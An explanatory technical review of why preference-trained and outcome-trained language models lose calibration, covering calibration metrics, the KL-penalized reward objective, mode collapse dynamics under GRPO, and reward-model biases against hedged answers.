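# Does reward maximization explain calibration loss in both preference-trained and outcome-trained language models?

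## Calibration and the two kinds of reward training

A large language model is well calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. These models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pre-training fits a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a problem solver, usually with some reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The score, or reward, can come from human judgments of which answer is better or from a check of whether the answer is correct. Both kinds of training often leave models more confident than their accuracy justifies. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the same in both cases, partly because they measure different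 things.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration with a simple case: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The same must hold at every level of confidence p, so that

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

No finite test can check every value of p. Researchers therefore sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

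ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same score. ECE can also fall during reinforcement learning merely because accuracy rises. For both reasons, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Papers also bin predictions differently. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues,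 2022) puts an equal number of predictions in each bin. An ECE of 0.10 in one paper and 0.12 in another may therefore not reflect a real difference in calibration, and it is safer to compare values within one paper.

ECE has a larger limitation, which *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) mentions in a footnote. A system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For example, suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.4. The right answer has the higher confidence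 in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

If those four confidences rise to 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.94, their ranking is unchanged and AUROC stays at 0.75, but average confidence climbs from 0.70 to 0.97 on answers that are right half the time. A model can therefore become badly overconfident while its confidences carry as much information as before about which answers are wrong. Rescaling them would correct the overconfidence. If AUROC also falls, no rescaling that preserves the ranking will recover the lost information.

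### Three readings of confidence

A language model has no single confidence gauge, and researchers read its confidence in at least three ways.

Answer probability comes from the model's output distribution. For multiple-choice questions, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) rescales the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D to sum to one. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples 50 answers to each question, groups those that mean the same, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence.

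Stated confidence is whatever the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, such as "80%" or "highly likely". Self-evaluation also asks the model for a judgment, but takes the confidence from the probability of a response. In the procedure of Kadavath and colleagues, the prompt shows a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option, which they call P(True).

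These numbers need not agree, because each comes from a different prompt and a different set of output tokens. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine samples out of ten, so its answer probability is 0.9. Asked for a percentage, it might write 70%, and shown "Sydney" as a proposed answer, it might assign a probability of 0.4 to "True".

Tian and colleagues found such gaps on a real system, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model fine-tuned with human feedback. Its ECE on three sets of questions was:

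| Reading | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated percentage | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |

The stated percentage does best in every column. Yet Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the opposite order in newer open models. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, they report an ECE of 0.109 for answer probability, 0.113 for self-evaluation and 0.414 for stated percentages. The two studies used different models and different tests. Tian and colleagues scored the confidence in the answer the model preferred. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a separate percentage on each of four options, three of them wrong, so a model that gives almost any option a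 high percentage scores very badly. Answer probabilities over the four letters must sum to one, so they can't all be high. A claim that training "hurts calibration" therefore needs to specify how confidence was measured.

### Why the base model is the yardstick

Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy: at each position in the text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some kind of context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the model gives "yes" probability q. Its expected loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). At q = 0.7 this comes to 0.61, at 0.9 to 0.76, and at 0.99 to 1.39. The lowest point is at 0.7, the true frequency. As Guo and colleagues note, the general result is standard: expected cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the model reproduces the true conditional distribution. A score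 with this property is a proper scoring rule. (The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, is another.)

That argument concerns tokens, but users care about answers. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to answers with the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answers. Pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict its spread of answers from the question alone, before it writes the first token. Their experiments, which covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answering style, largely support this. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even models with under a billion parameters.

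Cross-entropy protects calibration only as long as the model does not overfit. Guo and colleagues showed that once a deep image classifier has labeled its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence. And Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. The base model is a good baseline for short factual answers but a less reliable one for long reasoning, where much of outcome training takes place.

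### Preference training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more cross-entropy training on examples of good responses. The resulting model becomes the reference model. It then writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human labelers mark the one they prefer in each pair.

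To turn these choices into a reward, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y) and

P(labelers prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

Only the difference in scores matters. If y₁ scores 1 point higher, the labelers choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. A second network, the reward model, learns to produce these scores. Its training minimizes −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is again a cross-entropy loss, so training pushes the reward model's predictions toward how often people prefer one answer to another.

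In the last step, the training objective changes from matching a frequency to increasing a score. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to score higher.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. It trains the language model on the labeled pairs with the loss

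−log σ( β log (π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log (π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the reference model, and β a constant. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption this loss has the same optimum as the RLHF pipeline. The equivalence rests on the exact solution of the RLHF objective.

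### Outcome training

Some tasks need no labelers because a program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and much of it uses the group relative policy optimization (GRPO) algorithm.

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it still worked with a trained reward model. Later recipes put a checker in its place. In the version written out in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the model makes a group of attempts at one question, and each attempt earns 1 if its answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then works out how each attempt did relative to its group:

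advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token receives the advantage of its attempt, and the update makes tokens from successful attempts more probable and tokens from failed attempts less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. Any mix of successes and failures gives nonzero advantages. With seven successes, for example, the one failure has an advantage of about −2.6.

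### The shared objective and its penalty

Both kinds of training fit one formula. For each prompt x, the model π should maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over answers y that π itself produces. In preference training r is the reward model's score, and in outcome training it is the checker's 0 or 1. The term D(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. PPO pipelines usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, whereas *DeepSeekMath* adds it directly to the loss, with β at 0.04.

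Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The first reason matters much less once a checker replaces the reward model, and many outcome-training recipes leave the penalty out. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, following an earlier recipe called DAPO, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert adds GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as further examples. In TMax, a recipe from Lambert's own group, a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set β to zero. The two kinds of training therefore reliably share only the expected reward, and any explanation of calibration loss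 that depends on the penalty cannot cover these recipes.

The KL divergence also has a direction. For two distributions P and Q,

D(P ‖ Q) = the average of log P(y) − log Q(y), over answers y drawn from P.

Forward KL is averaged over answers sampled from the distribution the model is supposed to imitate, and reverse KL, which the penalty above uses, over answers sampled from the model being trained. Supervised fine-tuning and pre-training minimize forward KL toward their data, because their cross-entropy loss differs from it only by a constant.

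Both directions of the divergence are zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. They can lead to different approximations when the model cannot match its target. Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of 0.495 each and a nonsense answer 0.01, and only two approximations are available. The narrow one gives the first good answer 0.98 and each of the other two answers 0.01. The wide one gives each answer a third.

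| Approximation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Wide (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Minimizing forward KL gives the wide approximation, because it heavily penalizes neglecting an answer that is likely under the target. Minimizing reverse KL gives the narrow one, because it heavily penalizes producing nonsense but only lightly penalizes ignoring the second good answer. This is why reverse KL is called *mode-seeking* and forward KL *mass-covering*. Researchers disagree about whether a large language model is ever in the situation of this toy example.

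### One cause or two?

Xiao and colleagues trace the first observation of calibration loss to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, to compare the model before and after post-training, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the four answer letters. The model was highly calibrated before post-training and significantly less so afterward. A loss of ability probably doesn't explain the change, because both versions had about the same average score on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried.

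Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar the year before. Their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening the distribution by dividing the models' raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed the problem on three different tests. This suggests inflated confidence more than lost information. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found the same pattern across six recent open models. The average ECE for answer probability was about 0.06 in the base versions and 0.22 in the instruction-tuned versions in their usual chat format, even though accuracy had improved.

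None of these comparisons isolates a cause, because OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained GPT-4, and released chat models have typically been through several different rounds of training. Ma and colleagues also saw overconfidence grow when they used GRPO with a reward based only on correctness, not human preferences.

Calibration loss after reward training may have one cause or two. On one reading, the source of the reward hardly matters. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching frequencies, while expected reward favors whatever output scores best, so a model trained to maximize it will put too much probability on too few answers. On the other reading, preference training and outcome training resemble each other only superficially, and each has a fault that would do harm even without the other. In preference training, labelers and reward models may favor answers that sound sure,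 while in outcome training, a checker gives no credit for well-placed doubt.

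## The view that reward maximization is the common cause

Supporters of a common cause start from the exact solution of the objective that preference training and outcome training share. If that solution is overconfident for almost any reward, a biased labeler or a coarse checker may make calibration loss worse, but neither is needed to explain it. Much of this argument is sound, but the mathematics doesn't fully support two of the strongest claims in its favor, that collapse is exponential and that every optimum is a single response.

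### The exact solution of the objective

Without a penalty, the model maximizes E[r(x, y)], the average reward weighted by the model's own probabilities. This average is highest when all the probability is on the response with the highest reward. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the optimal model gives the first a probability of 1, and it would do so even if the first led the second by only a thousandth of a point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. If several responses tie for the highest reward, all the probability goes to them, and any split among them gives the same average reward.

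Korbak and colleagues distinguish collapse from two more familiar failures of reinforcement learning, poor exploration and a flawed reward. Sampling every possible text equally often during training would not change the solution, and a model with a perfect reward would still produce only the single best text. They connect collapse with earlier reports of repetitive and less fluent output after reward training, in tasks from translation to code generation. In a footnote, they add that keeping the full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty, which bears directly on calibration.

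The KL penalty changes the solution. Written out for one prompt, the objective is

E[ r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π₀(y) ] = −β E[ log π(y) − log( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence between π and π₀ exp(r/β), except that the values of π₀ exp(r/β) need not sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π*, the objective is

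β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*).

Z depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so training cannot change it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, the target distribution π*. (This divergence is again a reverse KL, so a model that cannot match the target exactly may also neglect part of it.)

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. For any two responses,

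π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

The target multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β shrinks toward zero, the target approaches the collapsed solution, and as β grows, it approaches the reference model.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They conclude that the penalty prevents a model from collapsing. A supporter of the common-cause view can accept this and reply that the size of β matters. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual values of β for RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, even modest differences in reward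 produce extreme odds.

### How concentration becomes miscalibration

A model that concentrates its probability is not necessarily miscalibrated. Suppose a checker scores answers to a training question, giving 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. If the reference model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1, the target at β = 0.1 gives it 0.9996. A model that reached this target would be almost certain of the right answer, so its certainty would not be a calibration error.

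The error appears across questions that the model cannot tell apart. Imagine a model that must name the birthplaces of many minor poets from one country. It knows nothing about the individual poets. It has only picked up that 60% of them come from the capital, 30% from the second city and 10% from a port. Since every poet looks the same to it, it gives the same distribution over the three answers each time. Write p(a) for the chance that answer a is right and π(a) for the probability the model gives it. The average reward over all the poets is then

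Σ π(a) p(a).

The expected reward here is again a weighted average, with each answer's chance of being right in place of its reward. It is highest when the model says "the capital" with probability 1, which makes the model fully confident but right only 60% of the time. Expected reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the probability given to the right answer directly. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of that probability, which is a proper scoring rule, so training on it would have kept the model's confidence at 60%.

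This argument holds only for questions that the model cannot tell apart. A model with enough capacity and enough passes over the data could learn each training poet individually, and its certainty about those poets would then be justified. But most questions that a deployed model receives are new to it, so it has to rely on whatever general tendencies it learned in training.

With the penalty, the amount of overconfidence depends on the reward and on β. The numbers below illustrate this for a hypothetical reference model that is calibrated, so π₀ gives the three birthplaces probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

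When the reward is for correctness, each answer's expected reward is its probability p of being right, and its target probability is proportional to p exp(p/β). At β = 1, the three answers have weights of 1.09, 0.40 and 0.11 before normalization, so the capital gets a probability of 0.68.

For a preference reward, suppose the labelers see a pair of birthplaces only when one of the two is right, and they always pick the right one. They will then pick the capital over the second city in 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%, of cases. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces the percentages for every pair exactly if each answer has a score of log p, because exp(log p) is p. A well-trained reward model will learn those scores, up to a constant. The target is then proportional to p × exp(log p / β), which equals p raised to the power 1 + 1/β.

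| | Capital | Second city | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right, and reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Correctness reward, β = 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Correctness reward, β = 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| Preference reward log p, β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Preference reward log p, β = 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | below 0.0001 |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, that answer is "the capital" in every row and is right 60% of the time, so any value above 0.60 in the first column is overconfidence. If the model samples its answers, the same shift in probability that makes it overconfident also raises its accuracy, from 46% before training (the reference model) to 59% after training on correctness at β = 0.1.

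The labelers in this example have no fondness for confident prose. They never make a mistake, the reward model learns their choices perfectly, and the language model still ends up at 0.9995 on an answer that is right 60% of the time. This is probably the best argument for a common cause, since it leaves nothing in the feedback to blame. (The preference rows look worse than the correctness rows partly because of scale. The scores log p span 1.8 points between the best and worst answer and the correctness rewards only 0.5, so the same β is a weaker brake on the preference reward.)

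Slocum and colleagues derived the general form of the preference result for two responses. If raters prefer a response with probability p, the optimal model produces it with probability proportional to π₀ p^(1/β). When 80% of raters prefer one of two responses that the reference model rates equally, and β is 0.1, the optimal model produces the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. They predicted that this would make answer probabilities badly calibrated, and tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. After DPO, the model was less well calibrated on the multiple-choice tests TruthfulQA and MMLU than the supervised model they started from. They attribute this to the penalty rather than the reward, but the formula is the same under either explanation.

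### What a temperature can undo

The two rewards in the table distort probabilities in different ways. Temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used with a temperature T of 2.5 to flatten the distribution, raises every probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. At β = 0.1, the preference reward raises every p to the 11th power. A temperature of 11 therefore restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly, and it would also restore the original probabilities for any other group of questions, easy or hard.

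The correctness reward does not have this form. Under it the target's log-odds between two answers are log(p₁/p₂) + (p₁ − p₂)/β, and the temperature that brings them back to log(p₁/p₂) is

T = 1 + (p₁ − p₂) / (β log(p₁/p₂)).

The temperature needed to restore calibration in an outcome-trained model depends on which answers are compared. At β = 0.1, it is 5.3 for the capital against the second city, but 2.8 for the second city against the port. A temperature of 5.3 would repair the first pair but not the second, leaving the three probabilities at 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16. The right temperature also varies between easy and hard questions. When only two answers are plausible, it is about 6 if their chances are nearly even, 4.6 if they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 3.1 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. Using 6 for every question would lower a justified confidence of 0.99 to 0.92. So even if reward maximization causes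 both losses, a single temperature should repair preference-trained models more accurately than outcome-trained ones.

The exact repair assumes a calibrated reference model and a reward of precisely log p, while real reward models also score tone, length and much else. It also rescales the probabilities of whole answers. Ordinary temperature scaling does the same for a one-token answer, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, but not for longer text, because it renormalizes at every token. Slocum and colleagues show the difference with short stories from a DPO model, which began to break down into non-words at a token-level temperature of 1.4.

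The targets also imply that the effect on AUROC depends on the penalty. On two-answer questions, both rewards preserve the order of the questions by confidence as long as β is above zero, so ECE gets worse but AUROC doesn't change. Without a penalty, the solution gives every question a confidence of 1, and AUROC falls to 0.5. Overconfidence from a penalized optimum should therefore leave most of the information about errors in the model's confidence, while complete collapse should remove it.

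### Is every optimum a single response?

Ma and colleagues state the view for outcome training as a theorem. According to their Proposition 4.1, any model that maximizes expected accuracy on a question without explicit entropy regularization gives probability 1 to a single correct trajectory (one complete response, including its reasoning). If this were true, overconfidence would follow from the objective alone.

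The short proof in the main text treats the problem as a linear program. Expected accuracy is a linear function of the response probabilities, and the possible distributions over responses form a simplex, a shape whose corners are the distributions that put all the probability on one response. A linear function on a simplex always reaches its maximum at a corner, but it may reach the same maximum at other points too. For example, if a question has three correct derivations, a model that always writes the first has an expected accuracy of 1, and so does a model that writes each of them a third of the time.

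In the longer proof in their appendix, Ma and colleagues show that an optimal model gives no probability to wrong trajectories, but they acknowledge that any distribution over the correct ones reaches the same optimal value. They therefore conclude only that an optimal solution at a corner consists of a single trajectory. This is true of every corner by definition and does not show whether training ends up at one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove more generally that with a 0-or-1 reward, every distribution over correct responses is a global maximum, from complete collapse to an even spread.

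The failure of the proposition matters less for calibration than one might expect. All correct trajectories on a math problem end in the same answer, so every optimum gives that answer a probability of 1, even if the model spreads probability evenly over a thousand derivations. Measures based on the final answer, such as agreement among samples, will show full confidence however many derivations the model uses. There is also a single optimum again once the model has to treat different questions alike. In the example of the poets' birthplaces, the expected rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the only optimum without a penalty is to say "the capital" every time.

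Ma and colleagues give a second argument for how certainty leads to error. A network's raw scores change continuously with its input, so a model trained to be almost certain on one question will also be almost certain on inputs close to it. But changing one digit in a math problem usually changes the answer, so the model can be confident and wrong on inputs near a training question. This argument too still holds, because it requires the model to be certain of an answer but not to collapse onto one derivation. It does not show how far the certainty extends, and it is not specific to rewards. A network that has memorized its training set under cross-entropy has the same problem, as the overconfident image classifiers of Guo and colleagues illustrate.

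### Why the leading answer gains during training

When many solutions are equally good, the training process decides which of them a model reaches. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the expected-reward objective itself makes this process favor solutions that concentrate probability on few outcomes. They reduce the problem to a model choosing one outcome from a list. Each outcome i has a raw score zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities πᵢ. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in continuous time, so sampling noise and poor exploration do not affect the result.

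A change in zᵢ raises πᵢ and lowers all the other probabilities. Adding up the effects on the expected reward gives

dzᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) = πᵢ aᵢ,

where r̄ is the model's current average reward and aᵢ is the outcome's advantage over that average. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their scores, so

d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢ aᵢ − πⱼ aⱼ.

The update to an outcome's score is proportional to its current probability, because the model learns only from what it produces. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, and both right answers have an advantage of 0.4. The more probable right answer's score rises at a rate of 0.16 and the other's at 0.08, so the gap between them widens even though they are equally good.

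Reward maximization differs from cross-entropy training by the same multiplier. For a question whose right answer is a, the expected reward is π(a), and its gradient is π(a) times the gradient of log π(a). Cross-entropy training follows the gradient of log π(a) alone. In the birthplace example, cross-entropy training leaves a calibrated model unchanged. Maximizing expected reward changes the three scores at rates of +0.084, −0.048 and −0.036, so the model immediately starts to become overconfident.

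Sinha and colleagues propose cancelling the multiplier by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which they call inverse probability scaling. They prove that the idealized dynamics then settle at probabilities proportional to the rewards. They intend the method to restore lost variety, but it would also perfectly calibrate the model in the poets example, where the expected rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This is because dividing by π(a) turns the reward gradient into the cross-entropy gradient. The multiplier therefore accounts for all the miscalibration in the idealized setting.

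Lochab and colleagues find the same feedback in GRPO. The expected change in the log-ratio of two correct solutions at each step is

η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the learning rate, K the number of attempts per question and A⁺ the advantage that all correct attempts share. Finite sampling makes matters worse in two ways. If two solutions start out exactly equal, the formula gives no drift, but one of them will turn up more often in some batch by chance and take the lead. In their small test environment, with three correct outputs and the full distribution visible throughout, an even start ended in collapse onto an arbitrary winner. A solution that has become rare may also stop appearing at all. With eight attempts per question, a solution with a probability of 0.01 turns up in only 8% of batches, and in the others no update can help it.

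### How fast, and how inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues also claim that probability ratios grow exponentially and that collapse is unavoidable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or algorithm. They state in the abstract that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward. But in their theorem each advantage is multiplied by its answer's probability, so the change is not proportional to that difference. The relationship in the abstract holds for a different algorithm, the natural policy gradient, whose scores change at the rate aᵢ without the multiplier. Under that algorithm, two equally good answers would keep their relative shares, so the choice of algorithm does matter.

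The exponential rate has a separate problem. It would follow if the difference between the two update rates stayed constant or increased, but advantages shrink as the model improves. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the probability of a wrong answer is E, the average reward is 1 − E and every right answer has an advantage of E. The log-ratio of two right answers therefore grows at the rate E × (π₁ − π₂), which was 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, in the example above. By the time the probability of a wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the two right answers have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.11, and the rate is about 0.008, a tenth of its earlier value.

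*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that, in the discrete-step version of this update, the gap between the model's expected reward and the best possible one closes in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. It also proves that the gap cannot close faster except by a constant factor. In the birthplace example, the probability outside the top answer therefore cannot fall exponentially. When two answers are equally good, the log of the ratio between their probabilities drifts at a rate that fades like 1/t. The log-ratio therefore grows like log t, and the ratio grows like a power of t. If there is only one wrong answer, that power approaches one half, so doubling the ratio eventually takes four times as much training.

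A power of t still grows without limit, so in this idealized setting, with no penalty and no end to training, one of two equally good answers with unequal starting probabilities eventually takes nearly all the probability. That makes "inevitable" accurate under those conditions, but not "exponential". The rate matters in practice because real training runs stop. GRPO slows the fading somewhat by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage of a correct attempt is about 0.8 for a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, and still 0.1 at 99%. But at 99%, more than 90% of groups of eight attempts contain no failure and so produce no update.

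Sinha and colleagues also describe a point of no return, after which the leading outcome must win. Mei and colleagues give a counterexample with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best outcome started at a probability of 0.01 and the second best at 0.05, training first moved toward the second best, stayed near it for more than 7,000 steps, and then moved to the best. The delay may matter more for calibration than the eventual reversal, since a run that stopped during those steps would leave the model confident in the wrong choice.

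A KL penalty changes the outcome more fundamentally. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of KL or entropy terms "as long as the objective remains expected return", but adding such a term changes the objective. With a KL penalty, each outcome's reward becomes, in effect, r − β log(π/π₀). This lowers the reward for an answer whose probability has risen above its level in the reference model, so training pushes that probability back down. At the optimum, two answers with equal rewards have exactly the same relative odds as in the reference model, however small β is. An entropy bonus works similarly, but it pushes the probabilities toward a uniform distribution. Mei and colleagues prove that training with such a bonus converges exponentially fast to a distribution in which every outcome keeps some probability. Even with the penalty, training still favors answers with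 higher expected rewards, which is what made the model overconfident about the poets.

Elsewhere in their paper, Sinha and colleagues say more cautiously that the penalty opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. Their experiments support this weaker claim. In a grid world with two equally rewarded end points, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples went to the end point with 35 paths. Sampling the 42 paths evenly would have put 83% of samples there, so the grid's structure explains only part of the concentration.

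They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open language model, on puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding causal graphs that fit a set of observations, this time with a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. GRPO recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 10% of the valid Boolean expressions. Inverse probability scaling raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. The multiplier evidently matters in real training, even with a KL penalty. But every solution that counted was correct, so a model that gives the same valid graph each time has lost variety, while its certainty that the graph is valid is still justified.

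## The view that preference feedback does its own damage

The poets example assumed that labelers never made a mistake about which birthplace was right. The argument for a separate cause in preference-trained models does not rely on that assumption. A preference reward measures the share of people who favor an answer, which is not the same as the probability that the answer is true.

Suppose only two birthplaces are possible and the capital is right for 60% of the poets. Labelers who can't look the poets up choose the capital 85% of the time because they have heard of it. A perfect reward model will learn an 85–15 preference for the capital. Even if the language model then reproduced that preference exactly, it would give the capital a probability of 0.85 and be right 60% of the time, with all of the overconfidence coming from the labelers' preference.

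### What raters and reward models favor

Labelers often have to judge answers they cannot check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators who must give a rating when unsure may give one that reflects no preference, and that time pressure leads them to rely on superficial features. Confident wording is one such feature. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that, in every language tested, participants relied too heavily on answers with strong certainty words. The experiment did not measure the ratings that train reward models, so a bias toward confident wording in those ratings is plausible but not shown.

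The evidence on reward models is more direct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard reward-model benchmark. They gave each model the same answer in two forms, "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A wrong answer should score higher when hedged, but all five models scored the direct form significantly higher. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

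Fein and colleagues then found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Afterward, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they could not. So the models contained some information about their own reliability, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

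Reward models seem to penalize doubt more than they reward emphasis. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above ones with words such as "certainly", and gave negative scores to hedged ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced several surface biases in widely used reward models to their training data, which suggests that the usual pipeline magnifies small quirks in the data.

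Labelers may also favor familiar wording. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators prefer responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the responses are matched for correctness. Model judges, which can stand in for human labelers, appear to share this preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that judges appear to prefer their own writing because they favor text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it.

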